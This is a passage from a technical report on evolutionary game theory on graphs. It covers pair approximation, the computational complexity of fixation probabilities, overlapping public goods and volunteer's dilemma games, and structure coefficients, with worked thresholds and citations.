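| Volunteer's dilemma | b | −b | b | −b |

With linear payoffs, all terms involving more than one co-player vanish. With mild discounting, the larger products are present but small. Even if all four co-players cooperate, the products of three and four add up to less than 0.008b, in a payoff of about 0.69b. In the volunteer's dilemma, the coefficients do not shrink as the products get larger. A calculation that ignores the larger products may therefore be accurate for the discounted good but inaccurate for the volunteer's dilemma, although both games are nonlinear and have the same number of players.

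Suppose a player has three co-players, each of whom volunteers half of the time, and any two of their choices are statistically independent. This fixes the share of volunteers and the frequency of each pair of strategies, but not the chance that nobody volunteers. If all three choices are independent, that chance is 1/8. If the third co-player volunteers exactly when the first two differ, the number of volunteers is always zero or two, and the chance is 1/4. If the third volunteers exactly when the first two agree, there is always at least one volunteer. With b = 6c, the gain from volunteering is −0.25c in the first case, 0.5c in the second and −c in the third. In a linear public goods game, all three cases give the same average payoffs, because the average number of contributors is 1.5 in each.

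Whether the large products remain in the equation also depends on who competes with whom. Let each node play a single volunteer's dilemma with its neighbours, and let strategies spread by pairwise comparison. A volunteer earns b − c. A defector next to that volunteer always earns b, because at least one of its neighbours has volunteered. The volunteer's payoff minus the defector's is −c whatever everyone else does, so the product over the group cancels.

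The cancellation fails if every node organises a game, because the defector then also plays in games that its other neighbours organise, and on a square lattice these do not include the volunteer. The defector's payoff from such a game depends jointly on all five members, and the comparison adds the volunteer as a sixth node. Under death-birth updating, the product remains even with one game per node, because the competitors may be two steps apart.

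### Why the linear public goods game is easier

In the linear public goods game, each contribution enters a player's payoff as a single variable, even if every node organises a game and some contributions come from two steps away. Multiplying the payoff by s_i − s_j therefore again gives terms that involve at most a pair of nodes. Wang, Li and Szolnoki call this simplification "lucky" and note that more complex games may require triples.

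Group size does not change this argument. A linear public goods game with 500 players requires only pairs, while a two-player snowdrift game requires triples for the 1/N test. Larger products arise when the effect of one player's choice depends on the choices of others. In groups of three or more, nonlinear payoffs create this dependence, and group size only limits how large the products can become.

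Sheng and colleagues give another example of a large-group game that remains simple. In their version of the donation game for groups of d, a cooperator incurs a cost c once per group and gives a benefit b to each of the d − 1 others. One can replace each group with two-player donation games between every pair of members, each with benefit b and cost c/(d − 1). An individual who belongs to h groups then has h(d − 1) partners. Under death-birth updating, cooperation succeeds in two-player games on graphs if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of partners, so the condition here is b(d − 1)/c > h(d − 1), or b/c > h. Group size cancels out, even though a cooperator gives more in total in a larger group.

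*Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (2016) uses the term "truly multiplayer" only for games that cannot be written as a sum of two-player games. Its example is a game that rewards all participants if at least M of them cooperate. The linear public goods game does not qualify, because it can be written as a sum of two-player games.

When selection is not weak, the chain of equations does not end early for any game, even one with linear payoffs such as the donation game. This is because payoffs enter the copying probability through an exponential function, whose expansion contains every power of the payoffs.

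### The number of possible states

Stronger selection is thus a second obstacle for both two-player and multiplayer games. A population of N individuals with two strategies has 2^N arrangements. The probability that cooperators take over from one arrangement is the average of the probabilities for the arrangements that can come next, weighted by how likely each is to come next. This gives one linear equation per arrangement, so a 10 × 10 lattice has 2^100 equations, or about 10^30. If opposite edges of the lattice are joined, shifts, rotations and reflections allow up to 800 arrangements to be treated as one, but more than 10^27 equations remain.

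Some graphs are symmetric enough that far fewer states are needed. In a well-mixed population, only the number of cooperators matters, so N + 1 states are enough. On a star, only the hub's strategy and the number of cooperating leaves matter, which gives 2N states. Wang, Li and Szolnoki mention stars as one of the few structures on which exact results are feasible for any selection strength.

The large number of states does not by itself prove that the problem is hard. A well-mixed population of 100 also has 2^100 arrangements, but nobody has to list them. A less obvious shortcut might exist for every graph.

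### How hard the general problem is

Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2015), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, show that such a shortcut would have consequences far outside biology. They study two-player games under birth-death updating, where links may be one-way and the graph that determines payoffs may differ from the graph along which offspring spread. A single mutant appears at a random node, and they ask whether its type can take over at all and how likely this is, to within a given error.

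To classify the answers they use four standard classes of problems:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An example is whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.
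- #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many choices make the formula true.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

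The results depend on how payoffs translate into fitness. Under what the paper calls linear fitness, an individual's fitness equals its payoff, or zero if the payoff is negative. The term does not refer to payoffs that are linear in the number of cooperators. Under exponential fitness, every individual has some chance to reproduce.

| Model | Can the mutant's type take over? | How likely is it? |
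|---|---|---|
| Only mutants reproduce, linear fitness | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Both types reproduce, linear fitness, one graph for payoffs and offspring | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Both types reproduce, linear fitness, two graphs | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Both types reproduce, exponential fitness, two graphs | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| Well-mixed population | In P | In P |
| No selection | In P | In P |

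With exponential fitness, the first question is easy because a takeover is possible whenever the graph is connected. The second question is still as hard as before.

Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues prove these results by constructing populations that carry out computations. For NP, they turn a logical formula into a graph that mutants can take over only if some choice of values makes the formula true. For #P, they start from two sets of nodes of equal size, with links between them, and build a graph on which the probability of a takeover is proportional to the number of ways to match every node in one set with a different linked node in the other. Counting these matchings is #P-complete.

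The PSPACE proof simulates a computer on a graph. It uses four nodes to store each true-or-false value, which depends on which of them mutants occupy. It uses one more node to carry out each instruction of the form "if these values are true, change that one". Mutants spread to the rest of the graph if the program accepts its input, and cannot otherwise. The proof adds many extra nodes from which the first mutant can start the program, which pushes the probability of a takeover close to 1 if the program accepts and close to 0 if it does not. Even a rough estimate of this probability would therefore show whether the program accepts.

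### What the hardness results rule out

If a formula gave the probability of a takeover for every graph and game and could be evaluated in polynomial time, it would solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time. Since PSPACE contains NP, P would then equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

The impossibility of a general formula is therefore conditional on P not being equal to NP. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues write in their abstract that some fundamental questions "cannot be answered by simple equations", but add the condition only in the discussion. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) are more careful in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, where they write that no simple general solution exists unless P equals NP. "Simple" also has to mean quick to evaluate, because the system of 2^N equations is an exact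 general solution, though not a usable one.

These are also worst-case results. If the conjecture holds, no fast method handles all graphs, but any particular graph may still be easy. The graphs in the proofs are elaborately designed and have one-way links. In the PSPACE proof for exponential fitness, the penalty for meeting one's own type grows with the size of the graph, so selection is very far from weak.

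The problem can be hard even when links are two-way and the game is familiar. In *Complexity of Spatial Games*, Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2022) consider a prisoner's dilemma on part of a square grid. All individuals update at once, and each adopts the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour. It is PSPACE-hard to determine whether one arrangement of strategies ever leads to another, or to compute a strategy's long-run frequency. The update rule is deterministic and responds to even the smallest payoff difference, so the result does not carry over to the copying rules in this report.

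If mutants have a constant fitness advantage and play no game, one can approximate their probability of taking over a graph with two-way links by simulating the process many times and counting the takeovers. This works because the runs are not too long. For one such model, *Fixation Maximization in the Positional Moran Process* (2022) proves that the expected number of steps is at most (1 + δ)N⁶, where δ is the mutants' advantage. This bound is enormous for a large population, but polynomial. *Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process* (2022) notes that, for a related model, it was an open question whether the exact probability is easy to compute. There is no general polynomial bound on the number of steps for games, and on the graphs of the PSPACE proof a run can take exponentially many. Simulation may still work well on a particular lattice or social network.

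Weak selection avoids the second obstacle but gives less information. It favours one strategy over another according to weights called structure coefficients. *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs* (2019) notes that these coefficients can be calculated in polynomial time, but that they show only which of two fixation probabilities is larger, not the value of either.

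The first obstacle remains under weak selection. Allen and colleagues show that the calculation takes polynomial time if the products in the expansion stay below a fixed size, but the exponent grows with that size. The linear public goods game requires only pairs of nodes, and a 10 × 10 lattice has 4,950 of them. The volunteer's dilemma with overlapping games involves sets of six nodes, of which the same lattice has about 1.2 billion. Symmetry reduces both numbers, but the second remains far larger.

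## Pair approximation, step by step

Pair approximation replaces the 2^N arrangements of strategies on a graph of N nodes with two numbers, the share of cooperators, x, and the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Under weak selection, the second number soon settles at a value that depends only on x. This leaves a single equation for x, much like the replicator equation, and for many games the calculation fits on a page.

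### Choosing the variables

Take a very large graph in which every node has k neighbours. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q(C|D) the probability that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. All other neighbours defect, so q(D|C) = 1 − q(C|C) and q(D|D) = 1 − q(C|D). In a well-mixed population, q(C|C) and q(C|D) both equal x, the fraction of cooperators. On a graph, copying makes neighbours more alike, so q(C|C) rises above x and q(C|D) falls below it.

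Two of these quantities are enough to find the rest. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from either end gives the same number, so

p_CD = x q(D|C) = (1 − x) q(C|D)

where p_CD is again the probability that a random node cooperates and a random neighbour of it defects. If x and q(C|C) are given, this equation yields q(C|D), and the frequency of cooperating pairs is p_CC = x q(C|C).

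### Closing the triples

Without selection, pairwise comparison changes the frequency of cooperating pairs at the rate derived in the previous section:

dp_CC/dt = [p_CD + (k − 1)(p_CDC − p_CCD)] / k

The obstacle is the two frequencies of triples. Pair approximation removes it by assuming that a node's neighbours are independent of one another once the node's own strategy is fixed. The chance that a defector has cooperators on both sides is then the square of q(C|D), and the triples become

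p_CDC = p_CD q(C|D)

p_CCD = p_CD q(C|C)

This closure came to game theory from ecology. Matsuda, Ogita and colleagues (1992) used it in *Statistical mechanics of population* for a lattice version of the Lotka–Volterra model of competing species or predators and prey. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) applied it to two-player games with any number of strategies in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*. In their slightly different wording, a player two steps away affects a node only through the neighbour in between.

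With the triples replaced, the pair equation becomes

dp_CC/dt = p_CD [1 − (k − 1)(q(C|C) − q(C|D))] / k

and contains nothing larger than a pair.

### Why the neighbours settle first

The right-hand side is zero when q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1). At that point, a cooperator's neighbour is more likely to cooperate than a defector's neighbour by exactly 1/(k − 1). The average of the two probabilities, weighted by the shares of cooperators and defectors, must be x. Together these two conditions give

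q(C|C) = [(k − 2)x + 1] / (k − 1)

q(C|D) = (k − 2)x / (k − 1)

In effect, each neighbour has the node's own strategy with probability 1/(k − 1) and is otherwise drawn at random from the population. With four neighbours and x = 0.5, two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with one third of a defector's. Even if 10% of the population cooperates, 40% of a cooperator's neighbours do.

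To see how fast this happens, hold x constant and divide the pair equation by x. Writing q for q(C|C), this gives

dq/dt = (1 − q)[1 − (k − 1)(q − x)/(1 − x)] / k

Near the settled value, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate (k − 2)/k, with time measured so that each individual gets an average of one chance to copy per unit. With k = 4 the rate is one half, so less than 1% of a small gap is left after ten units. Death-birth updating reaches the same value twice as fast because someone always fills the vacated place. Under pairwise comparison without selection, half of the comparisons lead to no copying.

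Holding x constant is justified because copying without selection does not change x on average, and payoffs change it only at a rate proportional to w. Wang, Li and Szolnoki express this as an expansion in w, where the term without w vanishes from dx/dt but not from dq/dt. So when w is small, q(C|C) settles long before x changes much, and we can replace q(C|C) with the formula above at every moment.

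The method requires at least three neighbours per node. With k = 2, the rate (k − 2)/k is zero and the settled value of q(C|C) is 1, which would mean that cooperators and defectors never meet. Cycles therefore need separate methods.

### Adding the payoffs

The remaining step is to find how payoffs move x. When w is small, node i copies neighbour j under pairwise comparison with a probability of about

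1/2 + w(π_j − π_i)/4

On a link between a cooperator and a defector, the probability that the defector switches therefore exceeds the probability that the cooperator switches by w(π_C − π_D)/2. Multiplying this by p_CD, which is now x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1), gives

dx/dt = (w/2) · (k − 2)/(k − 1) · x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

Here π_C is the average payoff of a cooperator who has a defecting neighbour, and π_D is the average payoff of a defector who has a cooperating neighbour. Averaging over all cooperators and all defectors would be a mistake, because many players have no neighbour with the other strategy and so cannot change x.

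In the donation game, the cooperator on such a link has k − 1 other neighbours, of whom (k − 1)q(C|C) = (k − 2)x + 1 cooperate on average. The defector has on average (k − 1)q(C|D) = (k − 2)x cooperators among its other neighbours, plus the cooperator it competes with. Both therefore receive the same average benefit, and the cooperator's payoff is lower only by its cost, kc. Cooperators gain from clustering, but the defectors they compete with gain just as much from being next to them. Cooperation therefore declines under pairwise comparison, however large b is.

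Under death-birth updating, each of the k neighbours fills the vacated place with probability 1/k plus a small correction. The correction is w/k times the difference between that neighbour's payoff and the average payoff of all k. Payoffs therefore affect x only when the individual who died had both cooperators and defectors as neighbours. Let Δ_D be the average payoff advantage of a competing cooperator over a competing defector if the individual who died was a defector, and Δ_C the advantage if it was a cooperator. Then

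dx/dt = w · (k − 2)/k · x(1 − x)[q(D|D)Δ_D + q(C|C)Δ_C]

In the donation game, the competing cooperator has (k − 2)x + 1 cooperators among its other neighbours and the competing defector has (k − 2)x. The individual who died had helped both competitors or neither, and the competitors do not help each other. One extra cooperating neighbour is left over, so both Δ_D and Δ_C equal b − kc, and cooperation spreads if

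b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had published this rule earlier in 2006, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, where they calculated fixation probabilities. The rule depends on who competes. If the individual survives and compares its own payoff with those of all its neighbours, Ohtsuki and Nowak find that b/c must exceed k + 2.

An exact result for finite graphs provides a check. For death-birth updating on a regular graph of N nodes, the condition in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* becomes

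b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2)

As N grows, this condition approaches b/c > k. With four neighbours per node, the exact threshold is about 4.02 for 1,000 nodes, 4.26 for 100 and 6 for 20. If N is 2k or less, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The approximation is therefore slightly too favourable to cooperation on graphs of a hundred nodes, and far too favourable on very small ones.

### The replicator equation on graphs

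In the donation game, the graph changes whether cooperation succeeds, but the gain from cooperating never depends on x. In other two-player games it does. With the payoffs a_0, a_1, b_0 and b_1 from the first section, the well-mixed payoff difference is

g(x) = x(a_1 − b_1) + (1 − x)(a_0 − b_0)

Repeating the steps above for these payoffs leads to the same kind of equation, in which g(x) + m takes the place of g(x). The shift m is a constant:

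Pairwise comparison: m = (a_1 + a_0 − b_1 − b_0) / (k − 2)

Death-birth: m = [(k + 1)(a_1 − b_0) + a_0 − b_1] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

A graph therefore shifts the line g(x) up or down without changing its slope. A well-mixed population has the same dynamics if we add m to a_0, a cooperator's payoff against a defector, and subtract m from b_1, a defector's payoff against a cooperator. Ohtsuki and Nowak call the result the replicator equation on graphs. It holds for any number of strategies, with one such adjustment for each pair.

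The adjustment represents competition between neighbours. A strategy benefits from earning a high payoff against itself, because its neighbours often use the same strategy, and from giving a low payoff to the other strategy, because the two often compete. Pairwise comparison weights both effects equally. Death-birth updating gives payoffs between players of the same strategy k + 1 times the weight of the others, so it favours cooperation more. In both cases, m shrinks to zero as k grows, and the equation reduces to the well-mixed one.

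The snowdrift game shows how far the shift can move an equilibrium. Suppose a driver who shovels alone loses c, two drivers who both shovel lose c/2 each, and both get home, gaining b, if either shovels. With b = 1.25c, the payoff difference is g(x) = 0.25c − 0.75cx, so a third of a well-mixed population shovels at equilibrium. On a graph with four neighbours per node, the shift m is −0.125c under pairwise comparison, which lowers the equilibrium to 17%, and 0.275c under death-birth updating, which raises it to 70%.

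These formulas depend only on the payoffs and k, so anyone who has analysed a two-player game in a well-mixed population can adapt the result to a regular graph in a few lines. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* does this for death-birth updating to estimate how population structure would affect its conclusions.

### From pairs of players to groups

Now let each node play one game with all its k neighbours. Under pair approximation, the number of cooperating co-players is still binomially distributed, as in the well-mixed population, but the probability x is replaced with q(C|C) if the player cooperates and q(C|D) if it defects.

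For example, with five players and x = 0.5, the chance that a defector has no cooperator among its four co-players is 0.5⁴ (about 6%) in a well-mixed population and (2/3)⁴ (about 20%) on the graph.

One neighbour's strategy is often already fixed by the situation. Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator on a link with a defector has one defecting co-player for certain and k − 1 random ones. Its average payoff is

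π_C = Σ C(k−1, j) q(C|C)^j q(D|C)^(k−1−j) a_j

with j running from 0 to k − 1. The defector on the link has one cooperating co-player for certain, so

π_D = Σ C(k−1, j) q(C|D)^j q(D|D)^(k−1−j) b_(j+1)

These two sums go into the equation for dx/dt as before.

Under death-birth updating, the strategy of the individual who died is fixed instead. In the volunteer's dilemma, a competing volunteer always earned b − c. If a defector died, a competing defector earned b unless its k − 1 other neighbours also defected, so Δ_D = b q(D|D)^(k−1) − c. If a volunteer died, both competitors had received b from it, so Δ_C = −c. Because q(D|D) and q(C|C) add up to k/(k − 1), volunteering spreads when

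b q(D|D)^k > ck/(k − 1)

With k = 4, q(D|D) is 1 − 2x/3, and setting the two sides equal gives

x* = 1.5[1 − (4c/(3b))^(1/4)]

If b = 4c, the equilibrium share of volunteers is 36%, compared with 29% in a well-mixed population with groups of five. If b = 2c, the share is 14.5%, slightly below the well-mixed 15.9%. If b is below 4c/3, volunteers disappear. When volunteers cluster, they waste effort on neighbours who already have a volunteer, but defectors elsewhere go without the benefit more often. Which effect is larger depends on the ratio of b to c.

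In the donation game, we need the closure only to find q(C|C), after which the payoffs depend on the average number of cooperating neighbours. In the volunteer's dilemma, we also use its independence assumption to calculate the probability that several neighbours all defect. That probability can be badly wrong even when the pair probabilities are right, as in the earlier example of three volunteers whose choices were independent in pairs but not jointly. The thresholds for nonlinear games are therefore less reliable than those for linear ones, even on a graph without loops.

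### Overlapping groups

If every node organises a game, each individual also plays in the games of its k neighbours, which requires a second layer of averaging. The other members of a neighbour's game are neighbours of the organiser, so their strategies depend on the organiser's strategy and not directly on the player's.

Li, Broom and colleagues (2016) worked this out for any two-strategy game under death-birth updating, in *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations*. For a random cooperator, the average income has these parts:

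- In its own game, it has k co-players, who each cooperate with probability q(C|C).
- In the game of a cooperating neighbour, one co-player, the organiser, cooperates for certain. The k − 1 others each cooperate with probability q(C|C).
- In the game of a defecting neighbour, the organiser defects for certain, and the k − 1 others each cooperate with probability q(C|D).

In each case the binomial distribution gives an average payoff from one game. Since a neighbour cooperates with probability q(C|C), the cooperator's total is

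own game + k[q(C|C) × (game of a cooperator) + q(D|C) × (game of a defector)]

The calculation for a defector is the same, except that b_j replaces a_j and the probabilities for its own neighbours are q(C|D) and q(D|D).

As before, the modeller has to fix the strategies that the competition implies, which is easy to get wrong under death-birth updating. The two competitors took part in the game that the dead individual organised, so that game certainly includes a cooperator and a defector besides the organiser. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki derive the same equation as Li and colleagues but make explicit that only the other k − 2 members are random.

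### The linear public goods game with four neighbours

The linear public goods game is a good test because we can do every step by hand. With k = 4, groups have five members, and each contribution c gives every member rc/5. Only the average number of contributions that reach each competitor matters, so we don't need binomial sums.

With one game per node, a player receives a share of its own contribution and of its four neighbours' contributions. With overlapping games, the player's own contribution counts five times, once in each game it plays. Each neighbour's contribution counts twice, in the player's own game and in the neighbour's. The 12 second neighbours, who are two steps away, each count once. The total is 5 + 8 + 12 = 25 possible contributions, which matches five games of five players.

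A cooperator's neighbours are more likely to cooperate than a defector's neighbours, by 1/(k − 1) = 1/3. For nodes two steps away the difference is (1/3)² = 1/9, because the influence passes through the node in between. These two fractions are enough to compare any cooperator with any defector it competes with.

In pairwise comparison, the competitors are neighbours. The cooperator's three other neighbours supply 3 × 1/3 = 1 more contribution than the defector's, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, which is worth one contribution, so neighbours make no difference. With overlapping games, the nine second neighbours on the cooperator's side supply 9 × 1/9 = 1 more contribution than the nine on the defector's side. The cooperator's other three second neighbours are neighbours of the defector, and the defector's are neighbours of the cooperator, so the cooperator's three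 supply 3 × 1/3 = 1 fewer contribution than the defector's three, and second neighbours make no difference either.

Under death-birth updating, the competitors share the neighbour who died. The cooperator's three other neighbours again supply one more contribution than the defector's, and this time nothing offsets it. With overlapping games, this advantage counts twice. The nine second neighbours that each competitor reaches through its three other neighbours give the cooperator one more contribution than the defector. The competitors are also second neighbours of each other, which gives the defector one contribution. The dead individual's other two neighbours count equally for both.

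The table gives the cooperator's advantages from each source, in units of rc/5. Cooperation spreads if their sum, multiplied by rc/5, exceeds the cost.

| Groups | Update rule | Own contribution | Neighbours | Second neighbours | Cost | Critical synergy factor r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of five | Well-mixed | 1 | 0 | None in the game | c | 5 |
| One game per node | Pairwise comparison | 1 | 0 | None in the game | c | 5 |
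| One game per node | Death-birth | 1 | 1 | None in the game | c | 5/2 = 2.5 |
| Overlapping games | Pairwise comparison | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5c | 5 |
| Overlapping games | Death-birth | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5c | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 |

Published formulas confirm these numbers. For overlapping games under death-birth updating, Li and colleagues find that r must exceed d²/(d + 2) in groups of d, which is 25/7 when d = 5. The general equation of Wang, Perc and Szolnoki also gives 25/7, and it gives 5 for pairwise comparison. For one game per node, *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (Su, Zhou and Wang, 2018) derives a condition for any game, which gives 2.5 for the linear public goods game with k = 4. The two values for overlapping games also agree with those Wang and Su obtained for a large square lattice by a different method.

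The same counting works for any degree k. The threshold under pairwise comparison is always k + 1, the well-mixed value. Under death-birth updating, it is (k + 1)/2 with one game per node and (k + 1)²/(k + 3) with overlapping games. With eight neighbours and no triangles, the well-mixed threshold is 9, and the two death-birth thresholds are 4.5 and about 7.4.

Overlap therefore removes much of the benefit cooperators get from the graph. With one game per node, a player gains as much from a cooperating neighbour's contribution as from its own. When games overlap, the player's own contribution counts five times and a neighbour's only twice, and part of a cooperator's contribution now reaches the defector it competes with.

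Pairwise comparison agrees with the well-mixed population only in games with a constant gain from switching. A cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same average number of cooperating co-players, (k − 2)x + 1 with one game per node, so their payoffs differ by that constant gain. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki call this agreement accidental but useful, because if a modeller adds a third strategy to the public goods game under pairwise comparison, any difference between the graph and the well-mixed population must come from the new strategy.

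In the linear game, dx/dt has the same sign at every x between 0 and 1, so on a large graph r* is the threshold for both fixation tests, ρ_C > 1/N and ρ_C > ρ_D. In the volunteer's dilemma, the sign changes with x, and each test requires its own average over x, as in a well-mixed population.

### More than two strategies

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki extended the method to multiplayer games with any number n of strategies. The settled neighbour probabilities keep the same form. A neighbour of a player with strategy i also has strategy i with probability [(k − 2)x_i + 1]/(k − 1), and has any other strategy j with probability (k − 2)x_j/(k − 1), where x_i and x_j are the population shares of strategies i and j.

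A single number j no longer describes a player's co-players. The payoff list needs an entry for every way of dividing k co-players among n strategies, regardless of who plays what. This is the classic problem of putting k identical balls into n boxes, and the number of ways is C(k + n − 1, k). With four co-players and two strategies there are five, from no cooperators to four. With four co-players and three strategies there are 15:

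| How the four co-players divide | Number of configurations |
|---|---|
| All four use one strategy | 3 |
| Three use one strategy, one uses another | 6 |
| Two use one strategy, two use another | 3 |
| Two use one strategy, the others one each | 3 |

The player can also have any of the three strategies, so the full payoff list has 45 entries. The probability of each configuration comes from the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes.

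For pairwise comparison, the resulting equation is

dx_i/dt = (w/2) x_i (π_i − π_i^(1))

where π_i is the average payoff of players with strategy i, summed over all k + 1 games, and π_i^(1) is the average payoff of their neighbours. For death-birth updating it is

dx_i/dt = w · (k − 1)/k · x_i (π_i − π_i^(2))

where π_i^(2) is the average payoff of their second neighbours. A strategy spreads under pairwise comparison if its users earn more than the players next to them, and under death-birth updating if they earn more than the players two steps away. The neighbours in these averages may use the same strategy i, which makes no difference to the sign but explains why the formulas look different from those for two strategies.

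To apply the equations, one splits each average into payoffs from single games. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki count at most (2n − 1)n different single-game averages under pairwise comparison and (n² + 2n − 1)n under death-birth updating. For four strategies, these limits are 28 and 92. They grow with the square of the number of strategies under pairwise comparison and with the cube under death-birth updating, so Wang, Perc and Szolnoki describe the computation as polynomial time.

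This count leaves out the work inside each average, which is a sum over the configurations of the remaining co-players. With four strategies, three unknown co-players have 20 configurations and seven have 120. For a fixed number of neighbours, the total work is still polynomial in the number of strategies, but it grows exponentially if both numbers increase together. This rarely matters, because most models have three or four strategies and few neighbours. With linear payoffs, a short formula replaces the sums.

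Pair approximation is consistent with the proofs that the general problem is computationally hard, because those proofs encode computations in the detailed layout of a graph, and pair approximation keeps only the graph's degree k. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki use the equations to study players who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors, and find levels of punishment that work on graphs but not in well-mixed populations.

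### When the approximation should hold

The derivation assumes a very large graph on which all nodes have the same degree. The exact condition for the donation game indicates roughly how large the error is on smaller graphs. The error from unequal degrees is harder to judge. Ohtsuki and Nowak report that b/c > k also matched simulations on random and scale-free networks, with k as the average degree, and conjecture that their equation extends to many irregular graphs. Averaging over degrees also hides which individuals cooperate, and the hubs of a scale-free network can have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

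The closure also assumes that there are no short loops. Strictly, it applies to an infinite tree, where the only path between two neighbours of a node runs through that node. Large random regular graphs come close, because short loops become rare as the graph grows. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) describes the two-player equation as a very good approximation for infinitely large regular graphs with negligible clustering. In a triangle, two neighbours of a node can copy each other directly, so they are not independent. Triangles also change how often a neighbour's contribution reaches a player when games overlap. The formulas contain no clustering coefficient to correct for either effect, which leads to errors in the public goods game under death-birth updating.

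Selection must be weak for q(C|C) to settle before x changes. In the donation game with k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01, death-birth updating changes x at a rate of at most about 0.0017 per unit of time, while the gap between q(C|C) and its settled value closes at a rate of 1. If payoffs were a thousand times larger, x would change as fast as q(C|C), and the formula for that value would no longer apply.

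For stronger selection, a modeller can keep the closure but track x and q(C|C) together, using the full copying probabilities instead of their expansion in w. Wang, Li and Szolnoki note that this version has no concise formulas and is not exact at the selection strengths where researchers use it. The modeller then has to solve the two equations numerically for each set of payoffs.

The equation for x describes the expected change in an infinite population, so it leaves out chance. Even if it predicts a stable mixture with 36% volunteers, a finite population without mutation will eventually lose one of the strategies. When selection is so weak that wN is small, this can happen before payoffs have had much influence. The predicted mixture then shows the direction of selection, but a simulation of a few hundred individuals may never stay near it.

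## Structure coefficients and their test by simulation

In a finite population, a modeller often wants to know which strategy replaces the other more easily. Under weak selection, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if

Σ σ_j (a_j − b_(d−1−j)) > 0

where j runs from 0 to d − 1. The weights σ_j are the structure coefficients. They depend on the graph, the update rule and the population size, but not on the payoffs. Anyone who knows them for a graph can therefore check any two-strategy game on it with a line of arithmetic.

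### Where the rule comes from

The rule subtracts b_(d−1−j) from a_j, whereas the gain from switching subtracts b_j. A cooperator with j cooperating co-players has j co-players of its own type, and so does a defector with d − 1 − j cooperating co-players, because the other j defect. Each coefficient therefore measures how much the payoffs of players with j co-players of their own type matter. Peña and colleagues call the difference a "gain from flipping" because it is what a defector would gain if everyone in its group changed strategy at once.

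The proof needs two facts. When w is small, products of payoffs appear only together with w² or higher powers, so the difference ρ_C − ρ_D is w times a weighted sum of single payoffs:

Σ u_j a_j − Σ v_j b_j

Exchanging the names of the two strategies swaps each a_j with b_(d−1−j) and changes the sign of ρ_C − ρ_D. This can hold for all payoffs only if v_j = u_(d−1−j). Substituting that into the sum gives the rule, with σ_j proportional to u_j.

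*Strategy selection in structured populations* (Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2009) proves this for two-player games, and *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale, 2013) extends the proof to d players. Both proofs require that copying probabilities change smoothly with w and that the update rule treats the strategies alike apart from their payoffs. They also cover populations with mutation, where a strategy succeeds if its average share is above one half.

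Swapping the names of the strategies turns the other test, ρ_C > 1/N, from a statement about a lone cooperator into one about a lone defector, so it does not link the weights of a_j and b_(d−1−j). The structure coefficients in this section therefore apply only to the comparison test.

### One coefficient for two players, d − 1 for d players

Multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number does not change the sign of the sum, so only their ratios matter. Two players have two coefficients and thus a single ratio, σ = σ_1/σ_0. The rule becomes

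σa_1 + a_0 > b_1 + σb_0

For the donation game this gives b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), provided σ is above 1. Tarnita and colleagues point out that σ can also be calculated from the donation game's threshold. For example, the rule b/c > k implies σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). The same σ then determines which strategy is favored in every other two-player game on the same graph.

| Structure, death-birth updating with rare mutation | σ | Donation game, large N |
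|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | (N − 2)/N | Cooperation never favoured |
| Star | 1 | Cooperation never favoured |
| Cycle | (3N − 8)/N | b/c > 2 |
| Large regular graph of degree k | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | b/c > k |

In the snowdrift game from the previous section, with b = 1.25c and four neighbours per node, σ is 5/3. The left side of the rule is then 1.5c and the right side is 1.25c, so shovelling passes the test. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1 and the left side is only c, so shovelling fails. We cannot tell from σ whether the two strategies can coexist, which requires the full payoff list.

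With d players, there are d coefficients and d − 1 ratios. From here on, the coefficients are scaled to add up to one, so that σ_j can serve as a probability if none is negative. Peña, Wu and Traulsen (2016), in *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games*, describe σ_j as the "effective" probability of meeting j co-players of one's own type. This differs from the frequency of such groups in the population because it also depends on who competes with whom.

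In a large well-mixed population, every σ_j equals 1/d, and the rule reduces to the earlier condition that the gains from switching have a positive sum. In a finite well-mixed population, σ_(d−1) is slightly smaller than the others, at (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), because a player cannot be its own co-player.

The shortcut through the donation game no longer works for larger groups. Let m be the mean number of co-players of one's own type, Σ jσ_j. Inserting the payoffs of the linear public goods game into the rule gives

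r* = d / (2m + 2 − d)

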